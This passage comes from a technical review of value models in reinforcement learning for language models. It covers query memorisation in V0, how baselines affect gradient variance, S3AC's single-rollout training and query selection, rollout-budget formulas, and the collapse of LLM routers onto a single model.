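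Evidence from robotics is mixed. *WCM* (2026) tested a PPO-style method whose performance on unfamiliar tasks rose and then fell. Fixing the value at zero everywhere gave better results on those tasks when performance on familiar tasks was similar, so the value model may have been overfitting. But *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (Korniak, Bagatella et al., 2026) found that methods using a learned value model improved more on new tasks than fine-tuning on successful attempts did, and that the improvement grew with the number and variety of training tasks. If the same holds for language models, a larger and more varied set of queries should do more to prevent memorisation than further passes over a small one.

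### Ignoring the context

V0 could also fail by memorizing queries and ignoring the policy's record, the opposite of the context shortcut. *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (2019) describes this problem in meta-learning, which trains a model on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. Suppose each task is to label pictures after a few labelled examples, and cats have the same label in every task. The model can memorize that label and ignore the examples. It will then do well on the training tasks but fail to adapt to a new kind of picture.

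The problem can't take this extreme form if the training tasks are *mutually exclusive*, meaning no single model can solve them all without the examples. *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation* (2020) makes tasks mutually exclusive by changing labels at random between them. If cats are class 1 in one task and class 3 in another, the model has to check the examples. *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness* (2021) points out that designing mutually exclusive tasks by hand takes a lot of work and isn't always possible.

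For V0, each checkpoint is a task and the capability context supplies the examples. The tasks conflict when one checkpoint solves a query that another fails, so remembering the query isn't enough to predict the outcome. It is enough for queries that every checkpoint solves or every checkpoint fails. V0's high cross-checkpoint accuracy shows that it uses the context. But it could be inferring only the policy's general level from the context and recalling each query's difficulty from memory, which would work well as long as the queries recur.

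The ranking loss doesn't discourage memorizing queries, because it rewards any method of scoring solved queries above failed ones. In the two-checkpoint example, a lookup table that scores easy queries 2.20 above hard ones reaches the lowest possible ranking loss without using the context. Using the ranking loss to reduce reliance on historical success rates can therefore strengthen memorization, which may partly explain why V0 overfitted when trained on ranking alone.

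Random relabelling would stop V0 from relying on a fixed memory of each query, but it is a drastic solution. A trainer could take half of the checkpoints and swap every success and failure, in both the context and the labels to predict. V0 would then also lose the general knowledge that some kinds of problem are harder than others, which it needs when the record is short. A milder option is to use each query at only one checkpoint, though that would leave V0 with at most 17,000 training examples.

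Zhang and colleagues could find out how much V0 relies on memory by repeating the context-size test on recurring queries, where V0's AUC is about 0.90 with 256 past outcomes. In the original test, apparently on withheld queries, its AUC was barely better than guessing with only 32 outcomes. If the AUC on recurring queries stayed near 0.90 with 32 outcomes, V0 would have to be remembering how difficult those queries are, because 32 outcomes give it very little information about that.

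## What is lost when the average replaces the query

The harm done by a value model that repeats the checkpoint's success rate depends on what the trainer uses it for. Using this average as a baseline makes training noisier, but in the simplest method it doesn't change the average direction of the updates. Using it to set rollout budgets or route queries does more harm, because both need predictions that differ between queries.

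### The average as a baseline

In the basic policy gradient method, a rollout y on query x changes the policy's weights by an amount proportional to

(R − b) × ∇ log π(y | x)

R is the reward, b is the baseline, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which the weights must move to make y more likely. Averaged over every rollout the policy might write, the part that contains b is

b × average of ∇ log π(y | x) = b × ∇(sum of all π(y | x)) = b × ∇1 = 0

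The probabilities of all possible rollouts always sum to 1, so no change to the weights can raise them all. Any baseline fixed before sampling therefore cancels out of the expected policy gradient, even one that ignores the query.

The noise does depend on the baseline. If ∇ log π has about the same length for correct and wrong rollouts, the noise in one rollout's update grows with

average of (R − b)² = p(1 − p) + (b − p)²

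where p is the policy's true success rate on the query. The first term is the randomness of the reward, which no baseline can remove, and the second is the baseline's squared error. The table applies this to the weak checkpoint in the two-checkpoint example, which solves easy queries 50% of the time and hard ones 10%.

| Baseline | Squared error | Total |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0 | 0.170 |
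| Mean of fifteen other rollouts | 0.011 | 0.181 |
| Checkpoint success rate | 0.040 | 0.210 |
| Mean of three other rollouts | 0.057 | 0.227 |
| None | 0.130 | 0.300 |

Predicting the average for every query produces about 24% more noise than perfect predictions, so the trainer would need roughly 24% more rollouts for equally precise updates. But the average is still more accurate than the mean of the other three rollouts in a group of four. A group needs at least six rollouts before the mean of the others is more accurate than the average.

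The average's squared error equals the variance of the success rates across queries, which is 19% of the reward variance in this example. Real queries probably differ more, since a table of query success rates removed nearly half of the reward variance in the SPO experiments. If the share is half, one other rollout on the same query is as good a baseline as the average.

### When a bad baseline changes the direction

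The proof that the baseline cancels no longer applies once the trainer rescales advantages separately for each query. GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of its group, which in a large group is close to √(p(1 − p)). This multiplies the update by 2 for a query with a success rate of 0.5 and by 3.3 for one with a rate of 0.1. The policy then follows the gradient of the average of 2 arcsin(√p) instead of the gradient of the average success rate, so very easy and very hard queries get extra weight. Dividing by the standard deviation of a large batch is much safer, because it rescales every query by the same number.

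Clipping also breaks the guarantee. PPO and similar methods take several update steps on each batch of rollouts and correct for the policy's changes by weighting each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. They clip this ratio to prevent large updates, so the baseline's contribution no longer cancels exactly.

The largest distortion can come from *bootstrapping*, which means using the value model's later predictions in place of part of the actual reward. PPO usually does this with generalised advantage estimation:

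advantage of token t = δ_t + λδ_(t+1) + λ²δ_(t+2) + …

Each δ is the change in predicted value from one token to the next, except at the last token, where it is the reward minus the last prediction. If λ is 1, the sum reduces to R − V(s_t), and the prediction is an ordinary baseline. If λ is below 1, errors in later predictions change how much credit a token gets. For example, if a step in a proof raises the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.6 but the value model still predicts 0.3, the step gets no credit when λ is 0.

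A value model that repeats the average μ at every position makes every δ zero except the last, so

advantage of token t = λ^(number of later tokens) × (R − μ)

With λ = 0.95, a token 100 places before the end gets 0.6% as much credit as the final token. The early steps of a long solution would have almost no effect on training, even if they decided the outcome.

### S3AC with one rollout per query

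A good baseline matters most when each query gets only one rollout, because there is no group to average. *S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares a learned value model with two methods that use the batch's mean reward as the baseline for every query. That mean is in effect an up-to-date success rate for the checkpoint. Of the two, REINFORCE++ also divides by the batch's standard deviation, and FlashREINFORCE limits how much the policy can change on each rollout.

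The table gives average benchmark scores with one rollout per query. The column for the 35-billion-parameter policy uses each run's best checkpoint.

| Method | Baseline | 35B policy | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++ | Batch mean | 70.4 | 40.4 | 25.0 |
| FlashREINFORCE | Batch mean | 67.4 | 36.0 | 30.4 |
| S3AC | Value model | 80.9 | 43.0 | 29.8 |

At 35 billion parameters, both methods with a shared baseline improved at first and then got worse. REINFORCE++ collapsed, with only about 6% of its training rollouts succeeding, while S3AC kept most of its gains through 1,600 gradient steps. But on the smaller R1-Distill policy, FlashREINFORCE finished slightly ahead, so a shared baseline doesn't always make training fail.

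Shen and colleagues also examined failed rollouts longer than 20,000 tokens. Rewards were 1 for success and −1 for failure. S3AC gave these failures an average advantage near zero on hard queries and below −1 on easy ones, whereas a batch mean would give every failure in a batch the same advantage.

The 10.5-point lead over REINFORCE++ can't all be due to the baseline, because S3AC also assigns credit token by token. In one example, the value model's prediction rose when the policy identified the candidate answers and again when it chose the right one. REINFORCE++ and GRPO-X, a modern version of GRPO, give every token in a rollout the same advantage. With eight rollouts per query, GRPO-X also had a query-specific baseline, the group mean, but S3AC still scored 80.5 to its 76.4, which suggests that token-level credit matters. With a 397-billion-parameter policy, the scores were 87.3 and 85.1.

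S3AC's method of choosing queries also helped. Without it, and with batches half as large, the single-rollout score at 35 billion parameters was 74.4, still above both rivals. Shen and colleagues could isolate the baseline's effect by giving every token in a rollout the same advantage, computed from the value model's prediction for the query alone, and comparing the results with those from using the batch mean. They did not report repeated training runs. S3AC took 27% to 40% more time per step than GRPO-X.

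S3AC's λ partly protects it from the bootstrapping problem. It uses λ = 1 − 1/(1.5T) for a rollout of T tokens, so the first token of a long rollout would get about 51% of the last token's credit even if the value model's predictions never changed.

### Learning from policies of different strengths

Like V0, S3AC's value model learns from policies of different strengths, so that its training data includes long, correct answers, which weak policies rarely produce. Only 5.0% of the initial policy's rollouts longer than 24,000 tokens were correct, compared with 61.8% after 1,600 steps of training. A value model trained only on the initial policy could learn to predict that long answers fail and keep predicting this later in training.

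The 35-billion-parameter policy scored 80.8 with a value model prepared on mixed policies and 79.9 with one prepared on the initial policy alone. The mixed data also contained five times as many rollouts and nearly ten times as many tokens, so the variety of policies may not explain the difference. The first value model was more accurate early in training, but the second caught up as it learned from new rollouts.

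Unlike V0, the value model in S3AC receives no information about which policy wrote an answer. Given only the query, it can at best learn an average over the policies of different strengths in the mixed data. S3AC corrects this by continuing to train the value model alongside the policy, with a learning rate five times as high and two passes over each batch instead of one. It therefore requires the retraining that V0 was meant to avoid.

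Some of the work went into stabilizing that training. The value model's new output layer has only 2,048 parameters, but it accounted for over 99% of the squared gradient in the first ten updates, so the usual clipping of large gradients would also shrink the updates to the rest of the network. Starting the layer with smaller weights cut the early loss from 0.72 to 0.45. Raising the clipping limit from 1 to 10 reduced the share of clipped updates from 99.7% to 12.5%, but the final loss was the same.

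### Choosing which queries to try

S3AC uses its value model before generation as well, to choose queries of medium difficulty. It combines the value model's predicted success rate p_c with the policy's record on the query:

estimate = (S + 3p_c) / (N + 3)

S is the number of past successes and N the number of past attempts, both of which shrink by 1% per batch so that old results fade. The prediction counts as much as three attempts. S3AC then accepts the query with probability

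0.3 + 0.7 × 4 × estimate × (1 − estimate)

which is 1 when the estimate is 0.5 and never falls below 0.3. For a new query with a predicted success rate of 0.3, the acceptance probability is 0.89. If the policy then fails eight times in a row, the estimate drops to 0.08 and the acceptance probability to 0.51, ignoring the fading.

If the value model only repeated the checkpoint's average, every new query would have the same acceptance probability, so selection would be random until the policy had built up a record on each query. That record would then gradually correct the mistake. V0 can't make this correction for a single query because it has no separate count for each one.

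Compared with uniform selection, this method raised the best score of the 35-billion-parameter policy from 79.0 to 80.5 with groups and from 74.4 to 76.9 with single rollouts. For R1-Distill-1.5B, both gains were 0.2 points. With groups, the method also reduced the number of rollouts discarded because all the rewards in the group were equal. Shen and colleagues didn't test the prediction and the record separately, so how much of the gain comes from the value model is unknown.

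### Rollout budgets

V0 does not reject queries, but it changes how many rollouts each one gets. Zhang and colleagues define the usefulness of B rollouts on a query with success rate p as

utility(B, p) = B(1 − p) × [1 − (1 − p)^(B − 1)]

This is the expected number of failed rollouts in groups that also contain a success. Groups without a success are excluded because they give GRPO no training signal.

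The derivation starts from a more natural measure, the sum of the absolute advantages in a group, which is 2√(k(B − k)) for k successes in B rollouts. The average of this sum has no simple formula, so the derivation multiplies the sum by half the advantage of a correct rollout, which leaves B − k, the number of failures. This also changes which queries get priority. The original measure treats success rates of 0.1 and 0.9 as equally useful, but under the final formula, 16 rollouts have a utility of 11.4 at a success rate of 0.1 and only 1.6 at 0.9.

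Suppose the trainer has 32 rollouts to split between one easy and one hard query at the weak checkpoint, and must give each at least two, as V0 does. With the correct success rates of 0.5 and 0.1, the best plan under the formula gives 2 rollouts to the easy query and 30 to the hard one. The total utility is 26.2, compared with 19.4 for an equal split.

A value model that repeats the average predicts 0.3 for both queries. Their predicted utility curves are then identical, so the best plan based on them is 16 rollouts each, and the trainer loses all the benefit of adjusting the budget.

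However, an equal split is not always best for queries with identical predictions. With 16 rollouts and two queries that both have a predicted success rate of 0.1, eight each gives a total utility of 7.5, but 2 and 14 gives 9.6. Eight rollouts will often contain no success, so the total is higher when most of the rollouts go to one query. Zhang and colleagues' procedure can also miss an equal split when that is best, because it adds rollouts one at a time wherever the gain is largest. At a predicted rate of 0.3, a third rollout adds 0.65, but every later one adds more than 0.7, so a procedure that started from two each would keep adding to whichever query it happened to pick first. The content of a query does not affect its budget in any of these cases.

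Zhang and colleagues tested the method by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 for 132 steps. They compared V0 with ordinary GRPO, which used 16 rollouts for every query, and with the same utility formula applied to each query's success rate from the previous epoch.

| Benchmark | GRPO | Previous epoch's rates | V0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 41.0% | 44.6% | 50.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 31.9% | 36.0% | 36.6% |
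| AMC 2023 | 85.8% | 87.0% | 89.8% |
| MATH 500 | 89.3% | 90.9% | 90.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 54.5% | 55.0% | 56.3% |
| Average | 60.5% | 62.7% | 64.7% |

V0 did best on every benchmark except MATH 500, where it was half a point behind the previous epoch's rates. Its largest lead over those rates, 5.6 points on AIME 2024, amounts to fewer than two of that competition's 30 problems. Without AIME 2024, V0's average lead falls from 2.0 points to 1.1, and Zhang and colleagues give no error bars.

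The test doesn't include a version of V0 that relies on the average, because the previous epoch's rates are also specific to each query, although they are out of date and don't exist during the first epoch, which was about a quarter of this run. The GRPO column is a reasonable substitute, since an average-only V0 would also give every query 16 rollouts if equal predictions lead to an equal split. By that comparison, predictions that differ between queries added about four points.

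### Routing by averages

Routing can go wrong in a simpler way. A router that knows only each model's average success rate chooses

best model for x = the model with the highest μ

The query x doesn't appear on the right, so every query goes to the same model. Cost doesn't change this. Zhang and colleagues have V0 predict a score that combines success with cost:

score = β × success + (1 − β) × (1 − cost)

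Success is 0 or 1, cost runs from 0 to 1, and β sets how much success counts. If a router uses only each model's average success and average cost, changing β may change which model it picks, but it still picks the same model for every query. *LLMRouter* (2026), a software library for routing, includes a baseline router that rates models by their wins against one another and sends every query to the highest-rated one.

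If a router selects policies only for accuracy, knowing a query's general difficulty isn't enough to choose between them, because a Rasch model ranks the policy with the highest ability first on every query. Routing is therefore a stricter test of a value model than setting baselines or budgets, which requires only the right success rate for one policy.

Knowing a query's difficulty helps when a stronger model costs more. In the table, the strong checkpoint's odds of success are nine times the weak checkpoint's.

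| Cheap model | Strong model | Gain from the strong model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

If the strong model is worth its price only for a gain of at least 0.10, the router should use it only for the medium-difficulty query. A router that used only the averages would make the same choice for all three queries.

### V0's routing test

Zhang and colleagues tested V0 as a router with eleven open models on twelve benchmarks. They varied β to trace a curve of accuracy against cost. V0's curve was better than those of two learned routers, EmbedLLM and Model-SAT. They show V0's results only on a chart and don't report how often it chose each model, so it is hard to judge how large its advantage was or how varied its choices were.

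The results for the individual models suggest that averages alone would do quite well here. Four of the eleven models are worth considering on average accuracy and cost:

| Model | Average accuracy | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 34.6% | 1,911 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 43.3% | 4,605 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 65.1% | 13,577 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 67.5% | 27,428 |

Cost is the number of tokens multiplied by a measure of model size. Each of the other seven models is less accurate and has a higher cost than one of these. A router that used only average success rates could still produce a respectable curve by choosing different models from this list as β changed. V0 has to beat that curve before we can conclude that its choices depend on the query.

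The 30-billion-parameter model is also the most accurate on eleven of the twelve benchmarks, so choosing the best model for each benchmark would raise average accuracy by only about a quarter of a point. The potential gain on cost is larger. Sending AMC 2023, OlympiadBench and the two Gaokao benchmarks to the 4-billion-parameter model would cut the cost by about 17% without changing average accuracy, assuming that costs are the same on every benchmark. These choices use the test results in hindsight, but they show what a router could achieve by recognising only the type of problem. Choosing a model for each problem could bring larger gains, which can't be estimated from benchmark averages.

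### Routers that collapse onto one model

Learned routers could avoid this problem because they receive the query, but many nearly ignore it. *LLMRank* (2025) reported that many routing methods send most queries to the single best model at a given cost. *When LLM Routers Overpay* (Lai, Chen and Ye, 2026) measured this pattern on RouterBench, a collection of results from eleven models. As the budget grew, several routers sent nearly every query to GPT-4. An oracle with advance access to every result, which picked the cheapest of the best-performing models for each query, used GPT-4 for fewer than 20% of queries.

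Lai and colleagues traced the preference to something very like the context shortcut. They split each router's score into two parts:

score of model i on query x = average score of i + remainder for i and x

Then they took pairs of models that did equally well on a query and counted how often the router preferred the more expensive one.

| Type of router | Full score | Average only | Remainder only |
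|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 97.6% | 98.6% | 46.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 78.8% | 94.8% | 47.7% |
| Pairwise ranking | 81.6% | 92.6% | 49.4% |
| Classification | 53.0% | 56.6% | 48.4% |

For the first three types, the average accounted for the whole preference, and what remained was close to chance. The regression router had shrunk its predictions for individual queries towards each model's average. The nearest-neighbour router used expensive models more as it averaged over more neighbours. Over-use of the strongest model also occurred on the training queries, so a failure to generalise does not fully explain it.

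When two models both succeed on a query, choosing the stronger one wastes money but loses no accuracy. When Lai and colleagues removed the averages, the routers often made more mistakes. Their router, EquiRouter, keeps the averages and learns to rank the models on each query, putting the cheaper one first when two do equally well. It matched the accuracy of RouterBench's strongest model at 89% of that model's cost, while the best competing router needed 98%. EquiRouter's highest accuracy was no better than its competitors'.

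EquiRouter's ranking loss compares different models on the same query, whereas V0's compares different queries for the same model. If V0 overrates one model on every query, this loss can't correct the error, and the router will send that model too many queries.

The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) calls the pattern "routing collapse" and lists EmbedLLM among the affected routers. Since EmbedLLM was one of the two routers in V0's comparison, beating it doesn't show that V0 avoids routing collapse.

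### How much the query adds

EmbedLLM has not always collapsed completely. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, tested routers on 15 datasets with 20 models of about 7 billion parameters each. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the average accuracies from that benchmark:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 48.8% |
| Best single model | 68.0% |
| EmbedLLM | 71.2% |
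| Model-SAT | 71.9% |
| Best model for each dataset, in hindsight | 73.1% |
| Any model that succeeded, in hindsight | 91.6% |

Choosing the model with the best average gives most of the gain over choosing at random, and using the query adds three or four points. The learned routers do slightly worse than a rule based only on which dataset a query came from. Li and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit may come from recognising broad subjects, such as mathematics or code. On queries that at most three of the 20 models solved, EmbedLLM was right only 23.2% of the time.

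With larger commercial models, the best routers were up to 4% more accurate than GPT-5, the best single model, or matched its accuracy at up to 31.7% lower cost. Several others did not match it. The commercial router OpenRouter was 24.7% less accurate than GPT-5, although it chose from a different set of models. A router that uses the query badly can therefore be much less accurate than one that ignores the query and always chooses GPT-5.

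In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found similar limits for 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The best results were 10.6 to 29.4 points below an oracle that always chose a successful model. The routers they examined favoured the models that were strongest overall, and their choices hardly changed on queries that few models could solve. Yet two good routers could choose different models on up to 70% of queries and have nearly equal accuracy, because the queries that only one of them got right were split about evenly between them.

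Part of an oracle's advantage can be luck, as in Cakiroglu and colleagues' shuffling experiment. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) raises this concern about its own results, in which no router beat the best single model on unfamiliar data when cost didn't matter. Lu and colleagues checked for this by sampling ten answers per model and counting a query as solved if most were correct. The oracle's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, so luck explains little of the gap on that benchmark.

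More training data did not close the gap to the oracle either. With about 13 times as many queries, a larger encoder and full fine-tuning, eight routers improved by an average of 1.24 points but remained about 13 points below the oracle. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026) also reports that many commercial routers do not account for query difficulty. The paper's own two-model router avoided the other faults it had identified, but performed no better than random routing, within noise.

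Lu and colleagues suggest that the query may not contain enough information to choose a model, and that routers should also receive part of each model's attempt. V0 uses each model's past results instead. To use partial attempts, V0 would have to predict values from partway through an answer, and the router would need extra compute to have several models start answering each query.
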